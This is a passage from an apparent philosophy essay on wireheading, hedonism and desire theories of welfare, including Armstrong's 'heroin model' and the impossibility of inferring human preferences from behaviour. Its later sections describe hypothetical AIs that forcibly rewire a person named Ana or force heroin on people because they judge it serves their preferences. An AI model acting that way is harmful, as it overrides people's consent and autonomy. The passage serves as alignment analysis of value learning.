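Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's original question to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality. So step 1 holds, at least for students. But Weijers also asked for their reasons, and about a third of those who refused the machine had broken the rules of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that it might malfunction. Some cited responsibilities to other people, which are a decent reason to stay out but have no bearing on which life is better for the person living it.

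### Telling people they are already inside

The most discussed rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. People who refuse to enter the machine may be unwilling to leave whatever life they already have. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested testing this by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already connected to.

Felipe De Brigard tried this in a study published in 2010. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard gave versions of this to 72 American undergraduates, about 24 for each version. When told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent chose reality, compared with 50 per cent when it was the life of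 a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. When he told them nothing about their real life, 54 per cent chose it. In a further version he added that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine.

The 13 per cent figure is often quoted as the result of the whole study, which makes the reversal look much bigger than it was. It comes from the scenario in which leaving meant a prison cell, and most people would hesitate to give up a pleasant illusion for that. The Monaco result is more interesting because half the students stayed even though leaving offered a life that was both pleasant and real. Neither a love of pleasure nor a love of reality can explain that choice. With only 24 students, though, the true share who would stay could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

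De Brigard took the results as evidence of status quo bias. The philosopher Basil Smith replied in 2011 that choosing to stay plugged in need not be a bias, because unplugging means losing everyone you know and starting again somewhere strange, and it is rational to want to keep your friends. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible cause of the results, and points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning there.

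### Advice for Boris

De Brigard's reversal is also flawed because it makes the machine the status quo, so any bias towards the status quo now favours the machine. Weijers tried to remove the status quo. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now live in one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers told students to ignore the effects on everyone else and say what was best for Boris. Of 77 students, 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent who had accepted Nozick's original offer.

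*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) uses the versions in between to break down that 40-point shift. A cleaner description of the machine accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and neutralising the status quo for the last 12. An earlier survey of 217 students also found a difference of about 12 points for the status quo.

Twelve points is about a seventh of the original 84 per cent who refused. If choosing for a stranger works partly by weakening people's attachment to their own situation, status quo bias might account for 24 points, which is still under a third. Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* presented this bias as the best explanation of the refusals, but his later figures suggest it has a smaller effect. Even 12 points may be too many, because Boris's history also differs in that nearly all his worst experiences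 happened in reality, and readers may simply feel that his real life has gone badly.

A majority for the machine also does not show that most people accept hedonism. The machine offered Boris a vastly more enjoyable life than his real one. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone can think contact with reality is good for Boris and also think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives were equally happy and put it to 81 people online. This time 73 (90 per cent) chose reality.

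Critics object that Rowland didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good, and that people could choose reality without giving anything up, so even a hedonist with slight doubts about hedonism should choose it. Rowland's participants also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 would have told Boris to toss a coin, which largely answers the first objection. The second still stands. The survey is good evidence that most people value reality, but not that they value it much.

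Weijers's own survey is better evidence for that than he allows. Nearly half his students advised Boris to choose reality and give up a vastly more enjoyable life, and no consistent hedonist should give that advice.

### Real friends

Hindriks and Douven (2018) later found that 29 per cent of people would accept a machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that supplied the pleasure. A pill is less alarming than a tank and also leaves people in the real world, so the comparison doesn't clearly show which difference explains the result. Among people offered a pill that improved their overall functioning, 89 per cent accepted.

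Weijers surveyed American adults online about the machine again. Of 140 people who were offered it personally and told to consider only their own good, 42 per cent thought they should accept. Another 101 people read that all their family and friends had already gone into their own machines and could not be reached, and 68 per cent of them thought they should accept. Weijers concludes that we care more about people than about reality.

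This helps hedonists less than it first appears. In both versions the machine was far more enjoyable than life outside and supplied improved copies of everyone the user loved, so a hedonist should have accepted both times. Part of the change must come from how lonely the real world had become, but many people had apparently refused the first offer for the sake of their actual friends, which is a reason other than pleasure. A wireheaded humanity wouldn't have actual friends either.

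Together, the experiments weaken the old belief that nearly everyone would refuse the machine, since the number who refuse depends heavily on the wording. They don't show that people are hedonists. Most participants seem willing to trade some reality for enough pleasure, which is roughly enough to support premise 3, that *much* of what matters, though not necessarily all of it, depends on our aims.

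### What Ana would miss

A hedonist can answer that surveys record opinions about welfare, and opinions can be wrong. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent mistakes about the thought experiment very well. Löhr (2019), *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence against the idea that philosophers are immune to other people's biases. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had misread or resisted some part of the thought experiment.

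Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that morality distorts people's answers. Only a real life can help other people, so we may call it better even if it is no better for the person living it. Matthew Silverstein argues that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. If so, refusing the machine would not be evidence that we value anything besides pleasure. But his argument depends on unconscious motives for which nobody has produced good evidence.

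Hedonists also have a positive argument. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble bases hedonism on the "experience requirement", according to which something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects that being's experience. Ana has no friends but doesn't feel lonely, and she will never finish anything but is never frustrated. The loss of her aims will never feel bad to her, because the AI removed whatever would have made it bother her. Hedonists can say that the woman who begged her family to take away her stimulator was suffering, but Ana doesn't miss anything she lacks.

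Economists have tested something close to the experience requirement with real goods. In a design from the AEA RCT Registry (2023), participants choose for a man called Alex, who would like two books with original handwritten notes from their authors. He may instead get the same books with fake notes that nobody can tell from the originals. The experimenters measure how much of Alex's cash bonus participants will give up to get him the originals when he will never know which he has. *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* (Arrieta Zefferino), which appears to report the same study, found that most participants thought a person can be worse off without noticing: 42 per cent treated welfare as independent of what a person believes, and 29 per cent cared about both belief and reality. Another 22 per cent thought that only belief counted.

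The word "miss" also helps hedonists less than it seems to. A woman who dies painlessly in her sleep misses nothing, yet most hedonists think her death is bad for her, because she would otherwise have had more pleasure. So they already accept that a loss can be bad for someone who never notices it. They have to add that only lost *experiences* count, which is the point in dispute. Anyone who thinks friendship is good in itself will say that Ana has been deprived of it, much as the dead woman has been deprived of the rest of her life.

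### Raising the floor

Some people who care a great deal about pleasure also reject the electrode. The British philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering in all sentient life, but he considers drugs and electrodes crude stopgaps. *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (Pearce, 2026), a revision of a 1999 essay, instead proposes editing the genes that influence a person's hedonic set-point, the level around which their mood rises and falls. People would still think, love and pursue different projects, but their worst moods would be much better than they are now.

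Pearce answers the objection that engineered happiness isn't real by arguing that our present happiness set-point is genetic too. Natural selection fixed it, and natural selection favours reproduction whether or not the animal is happy. This is a good reply, since the set-point a person is born with has no special authority. His evidence that higher mood leaves motivation intact is weaker. He cites depressed patients whose interests broadened after brain stimulation, but raising a healthy person's mood may not have the same effect as relieving severe depression.

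Andrés Gómez Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, has a related proposal that he calls "wireheading done right". A person would cycle through different kinds of euphoria instead of holding one feeling constant, so that they could keep learning and working.

If either plan worked, people would keep their aims and the ability to change them, so premise 2 would not apply and the plan would fall outside the argument about extinction. Forcing either plan on anyone would still be wrong. But if an electrode produced more pleasure with fewer resources, a strict hedonist ought to prefer the electrode, and an AI that maximised only pleasure would choose it.

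### If the hedonist is right

*The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi, 2021) defines hedonism as the view that the best life for a person is the one with the most pleasure after subtracting pain. If this view is true, premise 3 is false and the argument about extinction fails, even if the AI has completely erased Ana's aims. A hedonist can still object to some kinds of wireheading, because the length of a life matters as well as how it feels.

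Suppose Ana is 40, and without the AI she would live another 45 years at an average of 2 units of net pleasure a year, for a total of 90. The chair gives her 10 units a year. If it also ruins her health and she dies after five years, she gets only 50 units, and the AI has harmed her even by hedonist standards. Nine years in the chair would give her the same 90 units as her life without the AI, so if the AI can keep her alive in it for any longer than that, a hedonist has to conclude that it benefited her.

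## Parfit's offer of an addictive drug

On a desire theory, Ana's life may be going extremely well, because the chair is now the only thing she wants. Desire theorists still seem better placed than hedonists to object to the chair, because she never asked for it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case in which someone creates a desire in order to satisfy it. He used it to argue that desire theorists shouldn't simply add up satisfied desires.

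### A craving without pleasure

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines telling you that he is about to improve your life by getting you hooked on a drug. Every morning you will wake up badly wanting another injection. The craving will feel neither good nor bad, but it will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. That need not worry you, because he will give you all the drug you need. The injections will also feel neither good nor bad, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

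Parfit expects you to turn him down, and to regret the addiction if he injects you anyway. But your objection may be fairly mild. You dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and carrying the drug around is a nuisance.

The case is a problem for the summative desire theory, on which every desire people have about their own lives counts towards their welfare. A satisfied desire adds to the total in proportion to its strength, and a frustrated one subtracts from it. Suppose Ana's other desires give her 10 points of welfare a day, her wish not to be addicted has a strength of 1, and the morning craving would have a strength of 8.

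Without the drug: 10 + 1 = 11 points a day.

With the drug: 10 + 8 − 1 = 17 points a day.

On the summative theory, then, the drug makes Ana's life better by 6 points a day, even though she objects to it beforehand and always regrets it afterward. Her objection would reverse this result only if its strength were above 4, and in that case Parfit could offer a stronger drug.

Parfit prefers the global desire theory, which counts only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of a life considered as a whole. Ana's preference not to be an addict is global, while her craving on a given day is local. She prefers the life without the drug whether or not she gets the injection, so on this theory the drug makes her life worse, however strong her cravings are.

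A simpler fix would be to ignore any desire that a person would rather not have. That would exclude both the craving and Ana's desire for cigarettes. Parfit rejects this fix because someone in agony intensely wants the agony to stop and would much rather not have that desire. If that desire didn't count, agony could not be bad for anyone.

The philosopher Chris Heathwood, who defends the summative theory, thinks the drug case fails, as he explains in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*. He says "global" is unclear, since Ana could also consider this morning's injection as a whole. He also doubts that the case is possible, because he finds it hard to imagine wanting something badly, knowing that you are getting it, still wanting it as you get it, and feeling no pleasure at all. If the injections are pleasant, he argues, the craving is no worse than a taste for morning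 coffee, and Ana's objection would be like the discomfort someone feels about innocent pleasures after a strict religious upbringing.

Berridge's stimulated rats ate more without seeming to enjoy it more, which gives some reason to think the case is possible. The comparison with coffee is persuasive mainly because people enjoy coffee, whereas Ana gets no enjoyment from the drug, only a daily task.

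The global theory also has trouble with irrational preferences. Parfit compares fifty superb years with an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living. On the summative theory, enough dull days add up to more than the fifty years. Parfit prefers the fifty years, and on the global theory that preference makes them the better life for him. Heathwood replies with a chain of lives, each twice as long as the last and about 95 per cent as good at every moment. A hundred years at 95 per cent seems better than fifty at full quality, two hundred at slightly lower quality seems better again, and so on down to the dull life. Anyone who accepts every step and still prefers the fifty years has circular preferences about whole lives, just as Ana has about cottages. A global theorist then has to accept contradictory verdicts or decide which of the preferences to correct.

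### When the global preference changes too

Parfit's drug doesn't change Ana's global preference, so she still regrets the addiction. An AI that thoroughly alters her also removes the regret. The invented numbers below show how much she values each life, depending on which one she is living.

| | Her ordinary life | The chair |
|---|---|---|
| Ana in her ordinary life | 6 | −10 |
| Ana in the chair | −10 | 10 |

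In the drug case, a person would prefer the life without the drug in both rows. Here, she prefers the life she already has in each row, so the global theorist needs a rule for choosing between the two preferences.

Parfit supplies a rule while discussing whether to go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. Suppose he would be mildly glad if he went to the party and very glad if he read the play. Then, he says, the play gives him the better evening. In general, the best alternative for a person is the one in which they would have the strongest preferences satisfied. If we apply this rule to Ana, the chair gets 10 and her ordinary life gets 6. The AI also controls the 10, and could have made it 1,000. The global theory therefore protects her from a drug that she would regret, but not from an alteration that makes her very glad of it.

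Commenting on Wei Dai's post, Kutta objected that nobody can adjust people's preferences to fit the world if people also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their preferences. Ana, for example, presumably does not want anyone to tamper with her mind. Zinke explains in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* how an AI could overcome this objection. It could change her highest-order preferences first and work down, so that she no longer objects by the time it changes her views on cottages.

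Zinke then describes a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already true. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine makes the person passionately want it to be even. If only satisfied preferences matter morally, we have a duty to plug everybody into the machine.

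Zinke finds this hard to accept but doesn't think that changing preferences is always wrong. Her examples include a teenager with a terrible voice who longs to be a pop star, and a couple who can afford only one honeymoon but disagree about whether to go to the sea or the mountains. Since nobody can satisfy these preferences as they stand, Zinke thinks it right to try to change them. But her examples are persuasive largely because the methods are mild. The parents might encourage the girl to paint, or introduce her to punk, and she can see for herself whether she likes it, but it doesn't follow that they may rewire her.

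To separate such cases from the machine, Zinke sketches the principle that we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only if satisfying them is impossible, for instance because they contradict one another. Ana's circular preferences fall under this exception. An AI could make them consistent by deleting her preference for C over A, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. That would be a small change, but the principle as stated doesn't require the AI to stop there. Zinke also concedes that preference utilitarianism itself gives no reason to put actual preferences first. The reason seems to be respect for autonomy, which has no obvious place in the theory.

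### Learning to want little

People's preferences also change to fit their circumstances without any machine. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what is available, as in the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He contrasts the fox, whose desires change without his noticing, with a Stoic or a Buddhist who deliberately tries to shape their own character so that they want only what the world provides.

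Elster observes that a utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the grapes from the fox, because the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he expects never to get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster also points out that if preferences adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying preferences would give no guidance in choosing a policy. Few humans are that adaptable, but an AI able to rewrite people's preferences could make them so.

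The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum apply the idea to poverty and to the position of women. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes Sen's remark that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire". Someone in dire circumstances may have learnt to be pleased with little. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes Vasanti, who for years seems to have thought her husband's abuse was painful and bad, but something women have to put up with. Satisfaction surveys of women like her will favour leaving things as they are. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, therefore agrees with Sen that the better measure is people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and to be, and by that measure Ana in her chair would do very badly.

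A report of satisfaction is good evidence of a good life only if people with good lives are more likely to give it than people with bad ones. Suppose 90 per cent of people whose lives are going well say they are satisfied, compared with 30 per cent of people whose lives are going badly. The report is then some evidence of a good life, because people in the first group are three times as likely to give it. If an AI has altered everyone to be satisfied whatever happens, the figure is 100 per cent in both groups, and we can't learn from the report which kind of life the speaker has.

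This reasoning assumes that a life can go badly for someone whose current desires are all satisfied. A summative theorist denies this, because on that theory Ana's welfare consists of her satisfied desires, which are therefore not evidence of it. So adaptive preferences show that we should not use satisfaction to measure anything else, but they don't refute the view that welfare is just the satisfaction of desires.

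### The risk of distrusting people

Distrust of adapted preferences can easily turn into contempt for the people who have them. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme raised their awareness. Afterwards they demanded water, electricity and a health visitor. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that nobody had to repair these women's preferences, because they had preferred clean water all along and would have chosen it if they had known they could get it. Another of Nussbaum's examples, Jayamma, carries bricks at a kiln for starvation wages and doesn't waste energy being upset. Baber thinks this is sensible, because Jayamma would gladly take a better job but has good reason to believe that nobody will offer her one.

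If Baber is right that a preference is a disposition to choose, Jayamma and the fox have unsatisfied preferences even when they feel no frustration. We can test this by offering them something better, because ordinary adaptation often leaves the disposition intact. An AI that thoroughly alters Ana changes her disposition too, so she will refuse cottage C even when she is fully informed about how quiet it is. Baber's defence of preference satisfaction therefore works for women who have learnt to expect little, but it gives Ana no reason to leave the chair.

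Nussbaum thinks some adaptations are for the better, as when a child gives up the wish to fly like a bird. She uses a list of central human goods to distinguish this child's case from Vasanti's. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum’s Adaptive Preferences*, objects that such a list can be disrespectful even if nobody enforces it. Nussbaum respects people's freedom to live by their own convictions, since she wants governments to provide opportunities and let people choose whether to use them. But if someone sincerely rejects an item on the list, the state still regards this preference as a mistake.

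The danger is worse if the judge is a machine. An AI that regards contented people's preferences as damaged has a motive to fix them, and may see forced alteration as a rescue. B-19's psychiatrist reasoned in much the same way. The programme in Andhra Pradesh is a safer model because officials gave women information and let them decide what to want. Sen's and Nussbaum's doubts about satisfaction support giving people more options, and citing them to justify rewiring the poor is a misuse of their work.

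### Earlier and later desires

Ana before the intervention and Ana afterwards disagree about which life is better for her, and a desire theorist has to decide whose desires count.

One answer is to judge each life by the desires the person has while living it. Heathwood accepts this answer and tests it on a hypothetical offer from an eccentric billionaire. You would move to a city that doesn't appeal to you, take up a career that doesn't interest you, and never see your family or friends again. A "complacency pill" would gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. More of your desires would be satisfied than if you stayed. Heathwood says he would refuse, but believes he would be better off if he accepted. Refusing does not seem irrational to him, but he leaves open what would make it rational.

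*From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change ...* (Heathwood, 2024) defends the same view against the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Dorsey's example is Faith, a respected Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests, or take a pill that permanently makes her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. Heathwood responds with a version in which Faith would lose her wish to be an astronaut merely by considering the decision a little longer. Nobody would call it imprudent to keep considering, yet in both versions she does something that changes her desire and then gets what she has come to want.

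The comparison is clever, but the reader may reasonably think that the difference between a pill and further thought is what matters. Faith does the thinking herself, and she could stop or reach a different conclusion. Heathwood would call this a bias against mind-altering pills, in which case the whole objection to alteration depends on a bias.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, reaches a similar position by showing that two attractive principles conflict. The first is that a life is good for you if you favour it while living it. The second is that life 1 is better for you than life 2 if you would prefer life 1 whichever of them you lived. Suppose that in life 1 you rate life 1 at 0 and life 2 at −2, and that in life 2 you rate them at 8 and 6. You prefer life 1 in both cases, so by the second principle it is better for you. But you are indifferent to life 1 while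 living it and favour life 2 while living that, so by the first principle only life 2 is good for you. Bykvist concludes that a life's value for you depends on how you feel about it while leading it, and gives up the second principle.

Without that principle, even Parfit's drug becomes harder to reject. An addict who regrets her addiction may still like her life as a whole more than she would have liked a life without the drug. In Ana's table, the relevant figures are again 6 for her ordinary life and 10 for the chair. Bykvist assumes that theorists who think only rational, autonomous and authentic preferences count have already excluded the rest. They could exclude Ana's desire for the chair on these grounds. If they don't, the theory permits forced alteration as far as her welfare is concerned, with the drawback that a person can benefit from losing everything she cared about.

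The opposite answer is to judge both lives by what Ana wants before the intervention. Her ordinary life then gets 6 and the chair gets −10, so the alteration is bad for her. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends a version of this. It considers a pill that makes a happy person abandon their goals, career and loved ones but raises their lifetime well-being, and it argues that taking the pill could be worse for someone who wants to honour their current attachments.

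This answer counts most directly against forced wireheading, but it also counts against many welcome changes. Heathwood imagines someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it at the first meal. If only the earlier desire counts, the dull usual dinner is better for them. The theorist must also specify when the relevant desires are held. If "what she wants" means what she actually wants when the question is asked, the chair is bad for Ana in the morning and good for her in the afternoon, and the AI can make its decision right by carrying it out.

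Wei Dai's time-inconsistency problem, in which an AI freezes its goal at one generation's preferences, is the same difficulty on the scale of humanity. Freezing the goal would stop the AI from gaining by altering preferences later. A commenter on Wei Dai's post, wedrifid, was content with this outcome because many living people care about future generations, and the frozen goal would include that concern. But it would include only as much concern as they happen to have. The drawback is easier to see in a single life, since few people of 60 would want their welfare measured by what they wanted at 16. Counting every possible preference equally also fails because, as another commenter, RobinZ, noted, each possible set of preferences has an exact opposite, so they all cancel out.

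A compromise is to give weight to all of a person's selves. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew draws on his own long decision about whether to adopt a child, and treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. In his view, the self making a decision should consider the future selves who will live with it, and perhaps the past selves whose sacrifices made it possible. He leaves the exact weights open.

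For Ana, the weights decide everything. Suppose that both she and the future selves she would have without the AI value her ordinary life at 6. She values the chair at −10 and her altered self values it at 10. If w is the share of the weight that goes to the altered self, the chair's score is

10w − 10(1 − w) = 20w − 10,

which exceeds 6 only if w is above 0.8. That seems safe enough. But if the AI makes the altered self value the chair at 100, a weight of about 15 per cent is enough. So the compromise permits or condemns the alteration depending on the weights, and it gives little protection unless there is also a limit on how much one self's enthusiasm can count.

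Letting the altered person decide afterwards is no better. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child he strongly opposes having. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad. The government still seems to have violated his autonomy. Ana would also be glad afterwards, and her gratitude would be easier to produce than his.

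The remaining option is to look at where a desire came from. As Heathwood reports, Dorsey holds that a desire cannot count in favour of an act if the person will have that desire only because of the act. This rules out the chair, since Ana wants it only because the AI put her there. But it also seems to rule out too much, as Heathwood's example of Steven shows. Steven will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, and is too depressed to care about the weather. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but one would also make him love the cold and the other the heat. He should take the one that makes him love the cold, even though he will have that desire only because he took the drug.

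A desire theorist can account for both Steven and Ana by counting induced desires unless someone induced them by overriding the person's existing desires without consent. This rule counts Steven's induced desires, because he had no wishes about the weather to override, but not Ana's, because she had a whole life's worth of wishes. It condemns forced alteration and allows Mr B's treatment, which he chose. The drawback, which Zinke identified, is that the theorist now cares about consent as well as satisfied desires. The rule also needs limits, because parents override their children's desires all the time, and most adults are glad to have some of the tastes that resulted.

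## An AI that forces heroin on a person

The person who injects Parfit's addict knows that she would rather not have the drug. In *Heroin model*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described an AI that forces heroin on a person because it has concluded that the person wants it. This AI is a value learner rather than an AI with a crude goal such as producing happy faces. As far as it can tell, it cannot change what people want. Premise 1, that altering people achieves the goal of satisfying their preferences, would be much stronger if it also held for value learners.

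### From holding back to forcing

Armstrong's AI can either force heroin on a person or not. The person then reacts in one of five ways, ranging from strongly seeking out heroin to strongly avoiding it. These reactions matter very little in themselves, but the AI uses them as evidence of what the person wants. The person will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on them, and will mildly avoid it otherwise.

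The AI considers five simple preferences, from a strong liking for heroin to a strong dislike. It also considers twenty compound preferences, in which the person's attitude depends on what the AI does. One is "strongly want heroin if someone has forced it on me, mildly prefer to avoid it otherwise". A strong preference counts for 2 when the AI satisfies it and −2 when it doesn't, while a mild one counts for 1 or −1. The AI assumes that the person is rational and so always acts on their preferences.

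At first the AI knows little about people except that they tend to think heroin is bad. It gives a probability of 45 per cent to a strong dislike and 45 per cent to a mild one. Even if all the remaining 10 per cent went to a strong liking, the expected values would be

force heroin: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

hold back: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

So the AI does not force heroin on the person at first. Then it learns how people actually behave, including after someone forces heroin on them. They desperately seek the drug if it was forced on them and mildly avoid it if it wasn't. Only the compound preference on the AI's list fits a rational person who behaves this way. Forcing heroin now scores 2 and not forcing it scores 1, so the AI forces it.

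The AI treats the compound preference as something that was true of the person all along, so it never planned to change anyone's preferences. Armstrong thinks that heroin overwrites what the person wanted, but his description and the AI's predict exactly the same behaviour, so observing behaviour can never correct the AI. The AI was safe only while it relied on a vague idea that people disapprove of heroin, and learning more made it behave worse.

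One commenter on the post doubted that the person was irrational at all, and another imagined a drug that does nothing except cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. A perfectly rational person would avoid this drug before ever taking it and seek it afterwards to relieve the withdrawal, but forcing it on them would still be terrible. So the AI is wrong both to assume that people are rational and to leave a simple desire to avoid pain off its list of possible preferences.

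In a further comment, the AI gives someone a single sock instead of heroin, and the person then goes looking for another. The formal structure is the same, but nobody would object. Whatever makes the heroin worse than the sock is missing from the model, and the designers would have to add it.

### Taylor's objection

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, whose conversation with Armstrong had prompted *Heroin model*, objected to it in the comments. The person in the model has no say in whether the AI forces the drug on them. Suppose every outcome after forcing is worth 1,000 less than the AI thinks. Someone who has already had the drug forced on them loses the 1,000 whatever they do next, so they seek heroin just as desperately as before. But forcing now scores 2 − 1,000 = −998, against 1 for holding back. Both versions of the preference fit everything the AI could observe, yet they lead to opposite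 actions. Taylor concluded that the model leaves the AI's choice undefined, because that choice depends on which version the AI favoured before it saw any evidence.

Armstrong replied that comparing any two utility functions requires normalisation, a rule that puts them on a common scale. He had first set up the model with reward signals and assumed that the AI would judge the size of a reward by how hard the person worked to get it, so a desperate search for heroin would be evidence of a very large reward. Taylor asked why the search wasn't evidence that going without heroin had become very bad, and Armstrong admitted that this was a good point. Olds's rats raise the same difficulty, because their lever-pressing could be evidence of either.

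Taylor also suggested a rule for normalising, in which the AI looks at whether the person tries to bring an event about or to prevent it. If they do neither, the AI should treat both outcomes as equally good, so it has no reason to interfere. This rule works well for Ana, who would fight off anyone who tried to inject her. An AI that assumed she was rational would learn from her resistance that she ranks being forced below being left alone. Armstrong's AI never gets this evidence because the person in his model cannot resist.

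They also disagreed about the name of the problem. Taylor thought "making preferences easier to satisfy" suggested an AI that makes people want whatever is already true, such as light travelling faster than 100 metres per second. Heroin might make preferences harder to satisfy, since an addict could demand twice as much as the AI can supply. Armstrong answered that replacing someone's hard-to-satisfy preferences about art and meaning with a single desire for heroin makes that person easier to satisfy. He added that heroin was only a first step, and that the AI would eventually wirehead the human. It could promise an addict heroin for saying that some function r was their true reward function. If it took the answer at face value, it could give itself any goal. Taylor predicted that a precise version of this argument would fail because of the same constant.

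*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* supports her on the mathematics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that even a perfect record of an expert's behaviour identifies the expert's rewards only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state of the world. The potentials cancel out of every choice the expert makes, but not when somebody else chooses the expert's starting state, as Armstrong's AI does when it decides whether the person will be an addict.

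Armstrong's value learner forces heroin on people because he put every preference on a scale from −2 to 2, which makes an addict's satisfied craving count for more than a sober person's satisfied mild dislike. He therefore did not show that value learners in general will do this. But Taylor's objection also means that the AI cannot conclude from a person's later behaviour that it should hold back. Its decision depends on a scale that some designer chose, possibly without noticing. For premise 1, this means only that a value learner *could* alter people by force while trying to serve them, not that it would.

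### One behaviour, several explanations

The heroin model contains one false assumption about how people turn their wants into actions. Could an AI discover the right assumption by watching people? Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, proved that it could not. They divide a person into two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. A planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The behaviour itself is the policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. In symbols,

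p(R) = π.

The AI observes the policy π and has to work out the reward function R. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and they usually solve it by assuming that the planner p is rational or nearly so. Without such an assumption, any R fits, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π produces the right behaviour for every R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI knows π perfectly from the beginning, so further observation would not help.

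Their other examples are easier to picture with Ana's smoking.

| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | To stop smoking | Sensibly, except when a craving overcomes her |
| Fully rational | To do exactly what she does | She always picks what she wants most |
| Fully anti-rational | To do anything except what she does | She always picks what she wants least |
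| Indifferent | Nothing | She follows a fixed script |

For the fully rational explanation, let R be 1 for whatever Ana does in a situation and 0 for everything else. A planner that picks the action with the highest R then reproduces her behavior exactly, including her complaints about smoking. For the anti-rational explanation, reverse the sign of R and have the planner pick the action with the lowest R. All four explanations predict every puff correctly, but depending on which one an AI accepts, it should help her quit, keep her supplied, stop her from doing anything she tries to do, or disregard her.

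Ana's cottages show the problem on a smaller scale. She chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If her reward function gives each cottage a number, it has to rank them, so the AI must attribute at least one choice to a mistake by her planner. If the ranking is A, B, C, the mistake is choosing C over A. If it is B, C, A, the mistake is choosing A over B. If it is C, A, B, the mistake is choosing B over C. Each ranking fits two of her three choices, and her choices don't show which one was the error.

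Adapting a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, the gap between the best value the AI could have achieved for someone and the value it did achieve. As an invented example, suppose the AI's options score from 0 to 10 under one reward function, and the opposite reward function reverses the scores. An option that scores 6 under the first function has a regret of 4 under that function and 6 under the second. The safest option scores 5, with a regret of 5 under both. So whatever the AI does, it cannot rule out a regret of at least half the worst possible.

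### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The theory that Ana is anti-rational is ridiculous, and scientists normally reject ridiculous theories by preferring simple ones. The conference version of the work, Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, shows why preferring simple theories is not enough here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

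Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The three ridiculous explanations are only slightly longer than that program, because each consists of it and a few extra lines, such as "return 1 if this is what she does, otherwise return 0". They are therefore among the simplest explanations, at least in any programming language that can express these lines briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the single digit 0, but they would need to know the true explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the ridiculous explanations either.

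A reasonable explanation of Ana's behaviour also has an opposite of about the same length. Reversing the signs of both her real reward function and her real planner, with all its weaknesses, leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged because the two reversals cancel. But an AI that accepted the reversed explanation would think she wants the opposite of everything she really wants. A program that looks for the smallest number is no harder to write than one that looks for the largest, so preferring simpler explanations hardly helps the AI choose between the two.

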